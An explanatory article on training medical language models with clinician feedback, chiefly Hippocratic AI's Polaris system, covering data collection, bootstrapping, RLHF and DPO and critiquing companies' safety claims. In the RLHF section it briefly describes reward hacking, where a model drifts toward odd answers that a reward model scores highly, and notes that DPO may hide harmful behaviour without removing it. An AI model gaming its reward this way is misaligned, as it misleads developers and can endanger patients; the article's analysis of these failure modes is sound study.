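# Clinician feedback in training medical language models, and what it can guarantee about patient safety

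## Medical language models and the companies that sell them as safe

A medical language model is a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, that a company has adapted to health care or sells for use there. Some telephone patients before an operation or after a hospital stay. Others answer health questions from the public, look up drug doses for doctors or write up consultation notes. Their makers often argue that these products are safe because nurses and doctors helped train and test them. Hippocratic AI, a Californian start-up, has made that argument since its launch in 2023 and has published its method in unusual detail. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, makes a similar argument for a product that reaches far more people.

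### How a language model is built

Development starts with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a word in an enormous body of text. A program compares each round of predictions with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. The result is a foundation model, a large model with broad training that developers can adapt to particular tasks. It has learned a good deal of medicine from textbooks and journal articles, but also from home remedies, outdated guidelines and forum arguments, and the prediction task itself doesn't identify the textbooks as more reliable. If asked a question about chest pain, a model at this stage may produce more questions about chest pain, because many web pages continue that way.

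The next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further on examples of good answers until it produces similar ones. For a medical product, the examples can come from clinicians. Hippocratic AI, for example, recorded licensed nurses talking with actors who played patients. Fine-tuning teaches manner and format well. It is weaker at teaching how serious different mistakes are, because the examples show only good answers and don't indicate that a tenfold dosing error is worse than a missing greeting.

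Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is meant to fill that gap. People read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use many of these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. In health care, nurses or doctors may do the marking, but they judge a text or a recorded call and do not see whether the patient took the right tablet the next morning.

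A model's parameters normally stay fixed between rounds of training. If a nurse spots a mistake in one call, that won't change how the model answers in later calls unless the company uses her correction in later training or adds a check around the model.

### Where the clinician comes in

Companies often describe their systems as having a clinician in the loop, meaning that a nurse, doctor or other licensed professional supplies or judges the model's answers. The phrase covers three jobs. During training, clinicians write or rate answers, and their work changes the model's parameters. During testing, they try out a finished version, often by calling it and playing a patient, and the company uses their judgments to decide whether to release it. During care, a clinician reads a draft before it takes effect or takes over a call that has gone wrong.

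Suppose a patient on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, gets an automated call a week after leaving hospital and asks whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore knee. It usually isn't, because the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. If 1,000 nurses rated answers during training and all of them marked down answers allowing ibuprofen, the model will probably warn this patient. But it may not have been tested on patients who use a brand name or mumble over the television. Even if it was tested on such cases and was right 99 times in 100, the patient who gets a wrong answer still needs a nurse, and whether one picks up depends on how the hospital staffs its phone line on a Sunday evening. The nurses' ratings don't affect that staffing, and a well-staffed line is no evidence of how often the model will be wrong.

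Hippocratic AI conflated training and testing from the start. In its launch release, under a heading about RLHF, Hippocratic AI (2023) reported that health professionals were rating the model's responses in order to train it. In the same passage, its chief executive, Munjal Shah, promised a test of the system: no role would launch until the people who do that job today "agree the system is ready and safe". In MedCity News' *Meet the Startup Promising to Deliver the 1st Healthcare-focused Generative AI Model* (2023), Shah again conflated the two, presenting the use of human feedback to shape the model as the way to validate it. RLHF does not validate a model, and a separate sign-off is needed because a model can earn excellent reward scores and still fail a sign-off by working nurses.

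### Four kinds of product

The harm a wrong answer can do depends largely on whether a clinician sees it before the patient acts on it, and on how many kinds of situations the product has to handle. Note-writing tools carry the least risk on both counts. They draft the record from the audio of a consultation, and the doctor who was in the room reads and signs it. A draft that omits an allergy can still mislead other doctors for years, but that doctor has had a fair chance to catch the mistake.

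Abridge, one of the better-known companies in this field, no longer works only on notes. Fred Pennic (2026), in *Abridge Unveils AI-Native Clinician Intelligence Platform with Enterprise-Wide Northwestern Medicine Rollout*, reports its expansion into real-time insurance claims and nursing workflows, with custom NVIDIA models. The doctor's signature is a safeguard for notes, but for each new task someone must decide who checks the output and when.

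Decision-support software answers a clinician's question, for example about a dose, and the clinician decides what to do. Doximity, an online network for American doctors, has launched a tool called Dose Check for this purpose. According to the summary in Benzinga's *Doximity Q2 2027 Earnings Call Transcript*, the company reported an error rate of 2.3% in AI drug-dose queries. The prescriber may catch such an error before it reaches the patient, but this protection is probably weaker than it sounds, because people look up a dose when they do not remember it. The rate also does not show how serious the errors are, since a harmless rounding error and a tenfold overdose each count once.

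Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* describes the role of radiologists in using and testing models that examine X-rays and CT scans and contribute to a draft report. In care, a radiologist reviews, edits and signs each draft. For testing, the company ran the models on 237,905 old exams that radiologists had read without AI. Panels of board-certified radiologists then judged a random subset of the cases in which the draft, the original report or both had flagged something, without knowing which source had flagged what. Across the conditions tested, the models added roughly 40% more confirmed findings. The seller ran this study internally, and because the panels reviewed only flagged cases, it cannot show what both the radiologist and the model missed. Still, the blinding is a strength, and the radiologists' role at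 each step is clear.

When a language model gives health advice to the public, anyone can ask anything, usually without a medical record, and no clinician reads the answer. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people bring health and wellness questions to ChatGPT each week. Much of this use carries little risk, such as preparing for an appointment or making sense of an insurance policy. The danger is under-triage, which means advising less urgent care than the patient's condition requires. Someone with the first signs of a stroke who is told that rest should help may lose the hours in which treatment works.

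OpenAI works with more than 260 physicians in 60 countries, who have reviewed over 700,000 example responses. Their comments become rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for marking an answer, and OpenAI uses rubrics of this kind in HealthBench, its set of health tests. OpenAI also asked physicians to write answers with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel reviewed 3,500 responses and rated those of OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 Instant model higher than the physicians'. This is a good result, but it comes from the company's own test of written answers, which did not track what happened to anyone who acted on them. OpenAI describes the rubrics as a means of measuring, so they belong to testing, and physicians do not monitor live chats. OpenAI also says the physicians' feedback shapes how ChatGPT responds, but does not explain whether the rubrics also supply a reward in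 training.

The same company also offers ChatGPT for Clinicians and OpenAI for Healthcare, which help professionals with documentation, research and care delivery. A result for one of these products would not carry over to the free chatbot, even if both used the same model, because the users and the checks differ.

Automated calls to patients fall between decision support and open advice. The patient hears the answer directly, but a hospital or insurer typically decides whom to call and about what. Sellers describe the calls as non-diagnostic, which is a narrower promise than it may appear. It means only that the software does not name a disease or prescribe a drug. Hippocratic AI's *Polaris 5.0* product page lists among its agents' skills telling patients when to stop their medicines before a procedure and responding to a patient who expresses suicidal thoughts. The company offers a clinical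 version from $9 an hour and an administrative one from $5, but one call can raise both administrative and clinical matters. For example, a man who calls to move an appointment may mention that his chest feels tight.

### Hippocratic AI

Shah has said the idea came out of a walk in December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT appeared, with Hemant Taneja, who runs the investment firm General Catalyst. Shah had already founded several companies. *Hippocratic AI*, an investor-side profile by Parikh and Arastu, recounts that Google bought one of them, the shopping search engine Like.com, and that another, the insurance business Health IQ, filed for bankruptcy in 2023. Hippocratic AI launched publicly on 16 May 2023 with $50 million and said it was building the first safety-focused language model for health care.

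The early evidence for that claim was mostly exam results. Hippocratic AI tested its model on 114 certifications and benchmarks, and the model beat GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, on 105 of them. The company reported a score of 88.6% on the registered nurses' licensing exam, against 76.2% for GPT-4. Such scores measure what a model knows on paper, but they are poor evidence of how it would handle a phone call with a confused patient. The company argued at the time that passing the doctors' licensing exam was not enough. It also scored the models on bedside manner, and its own model got 57.5% for putting the patient at ease, compared with 29.2% for GPT-4.

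The company now sells voice agents that call patients or take their calls. They handle intake questionnaires, scheduling, instructions before a procedure and follow-up for chronic illness. OhioHealth, a hospital group, piloted them for the long questionnaires that precede an annual Medicare visit. Parikh and Arastu quote Shah describing a strategy of releasing agents one job at a time ("Ship a colonoscopy preoperative nurse"), followed by a nurse for knee replacements and so on. He now refuses to describe an AI agent as a nurse, according to NEJM AI, a medical journal that interviewed him for its podcast in November 2026.

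The agents also now handle a wider range of tasks. In April 2026, Hippocratic AI (2026) announced AI Front Door, an agent that answers incoming calls on any topic, so that a patient can book a visit, ask about lab results and dispute a bill in one conversation. The 2023 pledge is harder to apply to such an agent. It is clear whose agreement the company needs before launching an agent that does one job, but no human has exactly the same job as an agent that acts as scheduler, billing clerk and triage nurse in a single call.

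Some patients are still excluded, or should be. A question-and-answer text on the company's AWS Marketplace listing excludes hospice care, mental health disorders and children under two. The wording looks automatically generated, and a buyer would want to see it in the contract. The hospice exclusion, at least, fits the podcast interview, in which Shah described a hospice-related use where the technology fell short of the emotional support families needed.

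The agents run on a system called Polaris. The company calls it a constellation, in which one primary model talks to the patient while specialist models check or advise it on single tasks such as drug doses. Hippocratic AI (2026) says that its engineers pretrain and fine-tune the models themselves. In *Polaris 4*, which presents the fourth version, the company's chief science officer stressed faster, more natural conversation as well as safety (Mukherjee, 2025). Hippocratic AI (2026) claimed that the fifth version beat voice-capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google across more than 50 benchmarks, again in its own evaluation.

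The newest version is Polaris 6 Ultra, which Hippocratic AI (2026) announced on 2 November 2026 as the first health care model with "bedside intuition". *Hippocratic AI Unveils Polaris 6 Ultra to Deliver Real-Time Bedside Intuition* (Jasmine Pennic, 2026) explains that the model plans its next sentence while the patient is still hearing the current one, and adjusts its pace to signs of emotional resistance. The system combines a primary model of 671 billion parameters with 30 supervisor models and 142 monitors. The company also applied reinforcement learning to the whole primary model and reported a gain of 18 points on an internal benchmark. Clinicians' ratings are only one possible source of the reward in reinforcement learning, so the term alone does not establish that clinicians shaped this version. A portal logs each planning decision against the transcript, and medical directors can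 review which risks the model flagged or put off. This provides some oversight during care, but it comes too late to correct what the patient has already heard.

Hippocratic AI's reported number of patient contacts has grown even faster than its models. The company cited 1.85 million patient calls when it released Polaris 3.0 in March 2025. That November, Hippocratic AI (2025) cited 115 million patient interactions and more than 50 large customers in six countries.

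| Version | Announced | Parameters, all models together | Patient contacts the company cites | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2.0 | October 2024 | over 3 trillion | – | Parikh and Arastu |
| Polaris 3.0 | March 2025 | 4.2 trillion | 1.85 million calls | Parikh and Arastu; Hippocratic AI |
| Polaris 4 | November 2025 | 4.1 trillion | 115 million interactions | Mukherjee; Hippocratic AI; Hippocratic AI |
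| Polaris 5.0 | April 2026 | 5 trillion | over 180 million interactions | Hippocratic AI |
| Polaris 6 Ultra | November 2026 | 7.4 trillion | over 323 million conversations | Pennic |

The count rose 62-fold within eight months, from 1.85 million to 115 million. Some of this must be real growth, given the list of customers, but the unit also changed from calls to interactions and later to conversations. The company did not define an interaction when it announced the 115 million, so the figure might include voicemails or text messages. This matters a good deal for judging safety, because a model can't give bad advice on a call that nobody answers.

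Hippocratic AI's last announced funding round, its Series C of November 2025, raised $126 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion. Six months later, in a release about new executives, Hippocratic AI (2026) gave the amount as $141 million, but that was the size of its Series B of January 2025, as Fierce Healthcare's *Hippocratic AI lands $126M series C to expand patient-facing AI agents* confirms. The company's stated total funding also rose by $126 million, from $278 million in January 2025 to $404 million after the Series C. By August 2026, Hippocratic AI (2026) was stating a total of $444 million, without naming a round that would explain the additional $40 million.

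### What a guarantee of safety would have to state

For judging these products, patient safety means how often harm occurs, weighted by its severity. For example, one calling service might cause 1,000 minor harms, such as a needless day of fasting, and no severe ones in a million calls, while another causes 100 minor harms and 10 severe ones in the same number of calls. If a severe harm counts as much as 50 minor ones, the second service is safer, with a harm score of 600 against the first's 1,000. If a severe harm counts as much as 200 minor ones, the second service's score rises to 2,100 and the first is safer. A company that publishes a single safety score has chosen this weight on patients' behalf.

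A guarantee of patient safety would have to name the harm, its maximum rate, and the patients and use it covers. For instance, it could state that among adults whom the service calls before a colonoscopy, fewer than one in 100,000 suffers a severe bleed or clot because of what the agent told them about their medicines. A hospital could check that claim against its records. Shah's 2023 pledge instead commits the company to a procedure (obtaining the agreement of professionals) and sets no limit on any harm.

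The company's later statements come closer, but their wording is inconsistent. In its August 2026 release, Hippocratic AI reported 99.89% correct advice in test calls and claimed more than 250 million interactions with "zero incidents of serious harm". A few paragraphs later, it claimed "zero safety issues in production". The second claim is broader because it covers issues of any severity, and whether it is true depends on what the company counts as an issue. Jasmine Pennic reports that in 2,778 real calls reviewed by clinicians, the new speech recogniser cut misheard medications and symptoms from 1.19 to 0.20 per 100 calls, or from about 33 errors to five or six. Most of these errors probably hurt nobody, but it is hard to argue that a misheard drug name is not a safety issue.

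Even a rate of one severe harm per million interactions would mean 250 people severely harmed over 250 million interactions. The average can also understate the risk in some types of conversation. If 245 million of the interactions were simple reminders and all 250 harms occurred in the 5 million in which patients described symptoms, the rate in those conversations would be 50 per million, fifty times the overall average. A hospital that wanted to use the agent for symptom calls would need the rate for those calls.

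## Collecting training conversations from nurses and doctors

The web has plenty of medical text but very few transcripts of twenty-minute phone calls between nurses and patients. A company that wants a model to make such calls therefore has to collect its own examples for supervised fine-tuning. The choice of examples affects safety because the model has not been shown how to respond in situations they leave out.

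Hippocratic AI published its procedure in March 2024, in the first technical paper on its Polaris system. *Polaris* (Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues, 2024) describes the original method, and later versions have probably changed some details.

### A heart-failure call, from script to transcript

Clinicians first write a script for one condition or procedure. One published script is for patients recently discharged from hospital after treatment for heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly and fluid collects in the lungs and legs. It lists about a dozen tasks. The nurse confirms the patient's identity, goes through each medicine and dose, and explains a low-salt diet. She then asks about breathlessness, chest pain, a dry cough, swelling, and whether the patient needs more pillows at night. She also asks about weight, because a gain of more than 2 pounds in a day or 5 pounds in a week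 is probably fluid.

The company also invents patients. One of them, Mary Adams, was born in 1950 and has heart failure. She takes potassium, lisinopril, Tylenol and 20 mg of Lasix, a drug that makes the body shed water. Her profile also includes blood results. Other profiles differ in the severity of the illness and in the patient's habits and personality.

An actor then plays the patient in a call with a registered nurse. The actors are told to make the call difficult. They state the wrong dose, mispronounce drug names, mention medicines that are not on the chart, give a blood sugar reading when the nurse has asked for blood pressure, or ask where to park. Each of these creates a situation that one of the specialist models is supposed to handle. The nurse is told to act as an ideal nurse would and to follow the conversation rather than the order of the script, so the patient can digress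 and the nurse can use the digression to build trust.

Afterwards the nurse marks where in the transcript each of these events happened and what the specialist models should have done at that point. If Mary said she takes 40 mg of Lasix, the nurse marks that the medication specialist should report a dose above the prescribed one. For the models that decide on escalation, the company had people play patients with a particular symptom and label three things in each call: the turn in which the patient mentioned the symptom, the turn by which the system had all the information it needed, and whether a human should step in.

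A good nurse's reasoning can be hard to see in a transcript. Mukherjee and colleagues give the example of a patient, Mary, who says "my shoes do not fit". They want the model to reason that tight shoes suggest swollen ankles, which suggest fluid retention, a sign that heart failure is getting worse. A nurse might reason this way silently and only ask whether Mary has weighed herself today. A model trained on that exchange could learn to ask about weight when a patient mentions shoes without learning why, and then miss the same sign when a patient says her wedding ring has become too tight. To reduce this risk, the company adds multi-step reasoning exercises to the conversations.

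### From one call to many training examples

Hippocratic AI makes one training example from each of the nurse's replies in a call. If the nurse speaks 40 times in Mary's call, the call produces 40 examples. In the twentieth, the target is the nurse's twentieth reply, and the prompt contains the conversation up to that point, the instructions for the call, the tasks still open on the checklist and any notes from specialist models.

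The model predicts the target one word fragment at a time. For each fragment, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the nurse said. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, so training pushes the model towards the nurse's wording. Engineers apply no penalty to the prompt, which they call masking, so the model reads Mary's words but does not learn to produce them. Masking is particularly important when the actor has been told to make mistakes, because without it the model would be trained to misstate doses.

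Developers more commonly keep a conversation in one piece and mask only the user's turns, which needs much less computing. If each exchange adds 100 words, a call with 40 exchanges is 4,000 words long. The 40 separate examples contain 100 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 82,000 words, about 20 times as many. Hippocratic AI uses separate examples despite the extra computing because its prompt changes during the call. Once Mary has answered the question about her ankles, that task disappears from the checklist, and a specialist's note about her Lasix expires after a while. A single long example would contain only one version of the checklist, so the model would learn many of the nurse's replies alongside the wrong instructions.

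### The model takes the nurse's part

After training a first set of models on these calls, the company had the primary model play the nurse in conversations with patient actors. Registered nurses reviewed its replies and rewrote poor ones. The company then trained the next version on the corrected transcripts and repeated the process. Mukherjee and colleagues report that this process, called bootstrapping, became more effective with more rounds, as the models began to handle new scripts and medicines. Other language models cleaned up the transcripts and varied the wording.

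A nurse can probably review one of the model's calls faster than she can conduct a call herself. Her review also corrects mistakes that the model actually makes, as when it forgets to ask about a patient's weight and she adds the question. A good nurse's own calls contain few of these mistakes, so they offer little guidance on them.

Bootstrapping still leaves a problem called exposure bias. During fine-tuning, the model predicts each word fragment from the nurse's preceding words, which are almost always sensible. On a real call it has to continue from its own words. If it begins a sentence awkwardly, it has to continue from text unlike any in its training, and its next words may be worse. In the Polaris work, this led to repetition, similar replies throughout a call and weak performance in unfamiliar situations.

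The company's remedy was self-training. It trained the model for a few steps, let it answer a sample of the training prompts with some randomness in its word choice, added those answers to the training data and trained it again. In *Polaris*, a companion article for general readers, Mukherjee and Gamble (2024) describe repeating the conversation training and the training with specialist models in this way, so that the system would generalise to other scripts and conditions.

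Self-training gives the model practice at continuing from its own phrasing, but it does not by itself make the medical content correct. The published description of this step doesn't mention a nurse checking the sampled answers. If the model tells Mary that a 3-pound overnight weight gain is nothing to worry about, and that answer goes back into the data, the next version will be more likely to repeat it. The nurses' original replies stay in the data and work against such errors, but only on points they covered.

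### Whose conversations to collect

There is a good case for using nurses rather than doctors for calls like Mary's, because nurses make these calls in ordinary care and know how patients talk about swollen feet and missed tablets. Doctors have more training in deciding what a symptom means, which matters more when a call departs from the script. Hippocratic AI used nurses for the conversations but had both physicians and nurses label cases in which two specialist models gave the primary model competing tasks. In one example, a patient reports a blood pressure of 140 over 90 and blames last night's miso soup. One specialist model supplies the normal range, while another instructs the primary model to tell the patient that it will inform the care team. The labels teach the primary model to put the escalation task first.

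Google, by contrast, left nurses' conversations out of the training data for AMIE, a research system that interviews patients by text chat and suggests diagnoses. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, Tu, Palepu and colleagues (2024) started from 98,919 transcripts of visits to more than 1,000 American clinicians over ten years and kept only dialogues between doctors and patients. This selection suits a system meant to diagnose, but it would leave out much of what a model for follow-up calls needs.

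The AMIE transcripts also show the strengths and limits of real conversations. They record what patients actually said, including slang, sarcasm and interruptions, and average about 150 turns per visit. Yet this huge collection covered only 168 conditions and reasons for a visit. Real recordings contain many examples of common problems but very few of rare ones, which an actor can present on request. If a problem comes up in one call in 5,000, a random sample of 10,000 calls will contain two examples on average and has a 14% chance of containing none.

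Privacy creates another difficulty. Hippocratic AI's training data includes some real calls, obtained and de-identified with consent. In the published example, a patient reads out a recent blood pressure measurement and the nurse answers that it is really good, but the transcript has a placeholder where the reading apparently was. A model trained on this exchange learns to call a reading good without having the number. Invented patients avoid the privacy problem, but their data do not always fit together. The profile of one invented patient, Mary Adams, lists an average red blood cell size of 81 femtolitres, which is normal. Calculating it from two other values in the profile gives about 71, which might make a doctor think of iron deficiency.

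Choosing human over synthetic dialogue partly means accepting less data in exchange for more care. Med-PaLM, a Google model for answering medical questions, is an early case of the careful approach. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) describes how five clinicians in the United States and Britain wrote exemplary answers to health questions. They removed questions they thought made poor examples, usually because they could not give an ideal answer, for instance when the necessary information was not known. This left 40 examples. Google could work with so few because it used instruction prompt tuning, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged and learns only a short sequence of numbers to place before each question. The filtering kept out bad answers, but it also removed questions that could have shown the model how a careful doctor says that the answer is not known.

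By contrast, Tu and colleagues used only a small amount of expert-written material to train AMIE (191 worked exam answers, 64 long answers and 65 summaries of medical notes). After the first round, much of the new dialogue came from self-play, in which copies of the model talk to one another. For each condition, the model wrote a patient history with the help of web searches. One copy then played the patient, a second played the doctor and a third decided when the conversation was over. A fourth, given the correct diagnosis, criticised the doctor, who then started again with the same patient. This improvement step was repeated twice. The team generated four conversations for each of 613 common conditions and two for each of 4,617 rarer ones, a total of 11,686 in every round of training.

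Recruiting nurses could not match that coverage at a similar price, and AMIE later outscored primary care doctors in text consultations with actors. But self-play is limited to what the model and its web searches can supply. The simulated conversations averaged 21 turns, about a seventh of the length of the real visits, and the simulated patient had instructions to answer honestly. Real patients forget tablets, understate how much they drink and confuse one drug with another. The actors in the Polaris calls misstate their doses on purpose, so those calls provide better practice with such errors.

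Google later used simulated conversations for automatic testing as well. In *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), the simulated patient holds back some details until the doctor asks, but answers truthfully. A company that trains and tests a model only with truthful patients will not find out whether the model believes a patient who is mistaken.

### What live calls added

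By 2026 Hippocratic AI also had data from its calls with real patients. *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) draws on the company's 115 million interactions, although its summary also gives a figure of more than 10 million real patient calls. The paper lists problems that curated data had missed: hesitation, indirect answers, other people talking in the background, and patients who change language halfway through a call.

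Many of the mistakes that looked like reasoning errors began as speech recognition errors. In an acted call, the nurse hears the patient's voice, but the original Polaris models received only the text from a speech recogniser. One-word answers were a particular weakness, because the recogniser could transcribe "no" as "now" or "five" as "fine". The company reports that an additional check, which compares similar-sounding words with the rest of the conversation, cut errors in one-word answers from 2.4% to 0.2%.

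The heart-failure script has six questions about symptoms and weight gain that Mary could answer with a single word. At the original error rate of 2.4%, the chance that the recogniser gets at least one of the six answers wrong is 1 − 0.976⁶, or about 14%, if the errors are independent. At 0.2%, it is about 1%. Not every error would reverse the meaning of an answer, but if the model receives the wrong answer, the nursing skill in its training conversations would not help.

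Background speech was a bigger problem. When the company's previous system had to pick out the main speaker, it made errors in 15.0% of cases, compared with 2.4% for the new recogniser. A recogniser expecting English could also turn the Spanish "sí" into "see" or the letter C, and general-purpose Arabic systems often got more than 30% of the words wrong in names of medicines. The company made these measurements itself. The problems are easy to believe in because the company is describing faults in its own earlier approach, but the size of the improvements needs outside confirmation.

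Live calls also showed that administrative calls can turn clinical. Patients mentioned one or more symptoms in 2.74% of scheduling calls. One woman who wanted an appointment described several falls, a blow to the head, a painful hip and severe weakness, and the system passed her to a member of staff. This is a single success that the company chose to report, so the percentage is more informative. At that rate, patients would mention symptoms in about 2,740 of every 100,000 scheduling calls, to an agent whose script might cover only dates and times.

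Data from live calls also miss errors that patients don't challenge. The records show when a booking fails or a patient says "no, that's not what I meant". If a patient politely accepts wrong advice about a dose, there is no such signal, and the call may even look like a quick success. To find these cases, a clinician has to listen to calls that appear to have gone well.

The company also uses clinicians' test calls as training data. More than 7,000 clinicians have made over 500,000 of these calls, and Mukherjee and colleagues report that the resulting labels help train the models that check the primary model's output. This is a sensible use of expensive expert time, but a call used to train a model can no longer serve as an independent test of it.

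### Gaps in what clinicians supply

Suppose Mary says her left shoe does not fit. Swelling in one leg can mean a blood clot, which needs urgent attention, whereas heart failure usually affects both legs. The published script includes a question about swelling but not about which leg is swollen. An experienced nurse would probably ask anyway, but if no actor played a patient with a clot, no transcript contains the question, and the model may respond with advice about salt. Such rare cases would barely affect an overall accuracy figure, so testers would reveal the gap only if they wrote cases outside the scripts and reported those results separately.

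Actors are also better informed than patients. They have read the profile, so they know the diagnosis and the correct list of medicines, while a real patient may know only that she takes "the little white one". Nurses played the patients for much of the specialist training, and a nurse who mispronounces a drug on purpose still knows which drug she means. Because of this gap, live calls should have, for example, more misunderstandings or more patients hanging up than acted calls with the same script. Another warning sign would be a medication specialist that reports dose errors in 10% of acted calls and 1% of live ones. Some difference is natural because actors are told to make mistakes, so nurses would have to listen to a sample of the live calls to find out how many errors the model missed.

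The habits of one country's health care are harder to notice from inside that country. Hippocratic AI's nurses held American licences, and its first system used 120 over 80 as the upper limit of normal blood pressure, citing American guidelines. The system would tell a patient in Britain with a reading of 128 over 82 that both numbers were high, although doctors there do not generally diagnose high blood pressure below 140 over 90 in the clinic. Manners also differ between countries, and Mukherjee and colleagues note that phrases from standard Arabic can sound stiff or confusing in the Gulf. American reviewers might approve all of this. To find such problems, a company would need to have local clinicians rate the same transcripts and look at where they disagree with the Americans.

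Bootstrapping can make an occasional mistake more frequent. Suppose the model produces 10,000 replies, 300 of them wrong, and the nurses catch and rewrite 240. The error rate in the data falls from 3% to 0.6%, but the remaining 60 errors now count as correct answers, and they are likely to be the ones that sounded most plausible to the reviewers. The next model learns them, and the same reviewers are likely to miss them again. In the 2024 procedure, the nurses who ranked answers for RLHF also came from the pool that had produced the conversations, so a misconception common in that pool could survive both steps. The model would then make the same mistake, in similar words, in otherwise unrelated calls. A fixed set of test cases, written by outside clinicians before the first round of bootstrapping, would show whether such mistakes become more frequent from one version to the next.

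## Training a model on clinicians' rankings

When a nurse rewrites a poor reply, the model gets one good answer to copy. If she instead ranks several of the model's replies, she also shows which ones to avoid. The score that RLHF derives from these rankings reflects which answers nurses prefer, but it is a poor measure of how much harm the lower-ranked answers would do.

### Four answers to one patient

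Suppose Mary, the invented heart-failure patient, says she has gained 3 pounds since yesterday. The model answers four times, with some randomness in its word choice, and a nurse ranks the answers from best to worst:

- A asks about her breathing and swelling, explains why the weight matters and promises to alert her care team today.
- B promises to alert the care team and moves on curtly.
- C thanks her warmly and gives advice about salt, but alerts nobody.
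- D tells her that weight goes up and down and that she needn't worry.

In the original Polaris work, the nurses saw the conversation so far and any tasks the specialist models had set. Mukherjee and colleagues asked them to put medical safety and accuracy first, and then to judge empathy, bedside manner, patient education and other features of the conversation. A nurse who found none of the answers acceptable had to write an ideal one. The guidance the paper mentions for judging whether an answer was acceptable is about conversational fluency, so the nurses apparently decided for themselves how dangerous an answer had to be to be unacceptable.

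A ranking of four answers contains six preference pairs: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D. The company excludes any pair whose preferred answer is unacceptable. If the nurse rejects both C and D, the company drops C over D and keeps the other five pairs. The paper doesn't explain the rule, but an obvious reason is that training on C over D would raise the score of C, which leaves Mary's care team uninformed.

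If all four answers are unacceptable, the nurse's rewrite is paired with each of them as the preferred answer, and her ranking of the four is not used. Her rewrite must also follow the specialist models' instructions, so that the primary model keeps learning to cooperate with them. A nurse who follows this rule can't use her rewrite to correct a wrong instruction.

### Turning pairs into a score

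The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and produces a number, r. To fit it, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the probability that a judge prefers one answer depend only on the difference between the two scores:

P(better answer wins) = σ(r_better − r_worse), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The loss for each pair is −log σ(r_better − r_worse), using the natural logarithm. The loss is 0.69 if A and D have the same score, 0.13 if A scores two points higher than D, and 2.13 if A scores two points lower. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce the total loss over all pairs. The reward model can then score answers that no nurse has read.

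Only differences between scores matter here. Adding 100 points to every answer would leave every loss unchanged, so no particular score means "safe".

The language model then trains against these scores. *PrivMedChat* (2026), which applies RLHF to medical dialogue, describes the usual objective: the highest possible average reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the model that came out of supervised fine-tuning. In symbols, the quantity to maximise is

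average of r(x, y) − β · KL(new model ‖ starting model),

where x is the prompt, y the answer and β the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new probability and its old one. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) commonly does the training, in small steps.

The penalty for moving away from the starting model matters because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those the nurses ranked. A model that drifts far from those answers may find odd ones that score highly, a form of reward hacking. But the penalty also preserves some of the starting model's faults. At the mathematical optimum, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a question has only two possible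 answers, the starting model gives the bad one 1% of the time, and the good one scores two points higher. The bad answer's probability falls to 0.14% with β = 1 and to 0.02% with β = 0.5, but no positive β brings it to zero.

### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same pairs but skips the reward model. *IIMedGPT* (2025), which applies DPO to medical tasks, sets out the derivation. At the optimum described above, an answer's reward equals β times the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so that term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the remainder into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

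−log σ(β log[new(better) / old(better)] − β log[new(worse) / old(worse)]).

Developers can minimise this loss directly, much as in supervised fine-tuning. At the start of training, every ratio is 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the loss falls to 0.63 with β = 0.1.

The loss also falls to 0.63 if the better answer's probability halves and the worse one's drops to an eighth. Both answers then become rarer, and the model gives other answers more often, including ones that no nurse has ranked. Developers therefore have to check the model's new answers as well as the loss. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a related finding, that DPO seems to teach models to suppress or bypass harmful behaviour from pretraining without removing it.

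The Polaris paper's section on RLHF describes how the company builds its pairs but names no algorithm, and the pairs would suit either method.

### What a pair leaves out

If 95 of 100 nurses prefer a warm answer to a curt one, the best-fitting score gap is log(95/5), or 2.94. If only 70 of 100 prefer an answer with the right dose to one with a dangerous dose that is easy to overlook, the gap is log(70/30), or 0.85. A reward model that fits both sets of votes perfectly therefore penalises curtness more than three times as heavily as the dangerous dose.

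Further training reproduces this imbalance in the model's behaviour. With β = 1 and two possible answers, the probability of a curt answer falls from 1% to 0.05%, while the probability of a dangerous dose falls only from 1% to 0.43%.

The reward model can fail to reflect the instruction to put safety first in the same way. Suppose one answer is warm but gives the wrong dose, and another is curt but gives the right one. If the reward model adds the effects of safety and manner, the warm answer scores about 2.1 points higher. A nurse who noticed the error would rank the curt answer higher, and training on enough pairs of this kind would correct the score. But a single score would keep the nurses' priority in every case only if even the smallest difference in safety outweighed the largest difference in manner, and the Bradley-Terry loss does not require this.

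The rule that keeps a bad answer from earning credit also removes the nurse's judgement about which bad answer is worse. In Mary's case, the nurse ranked C and D below A and B, and the company drops the only pair that compares C with D. The remaining pairs don't distinguish between C and D, although D could persuade Mary to ignore a warning sign and C only fails to pass it on.

Some medical preference pairs have little to do with danger. *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025) used DPO with more soothing versions of doctors' replies as the preferred answers and the originals as the rejected ones. This is a reasonable way to teach a gentler tone. But the pairs have the same form as pairs in which the rejected answer recommends a lethal dose, and standard DPO would treat them the same way.

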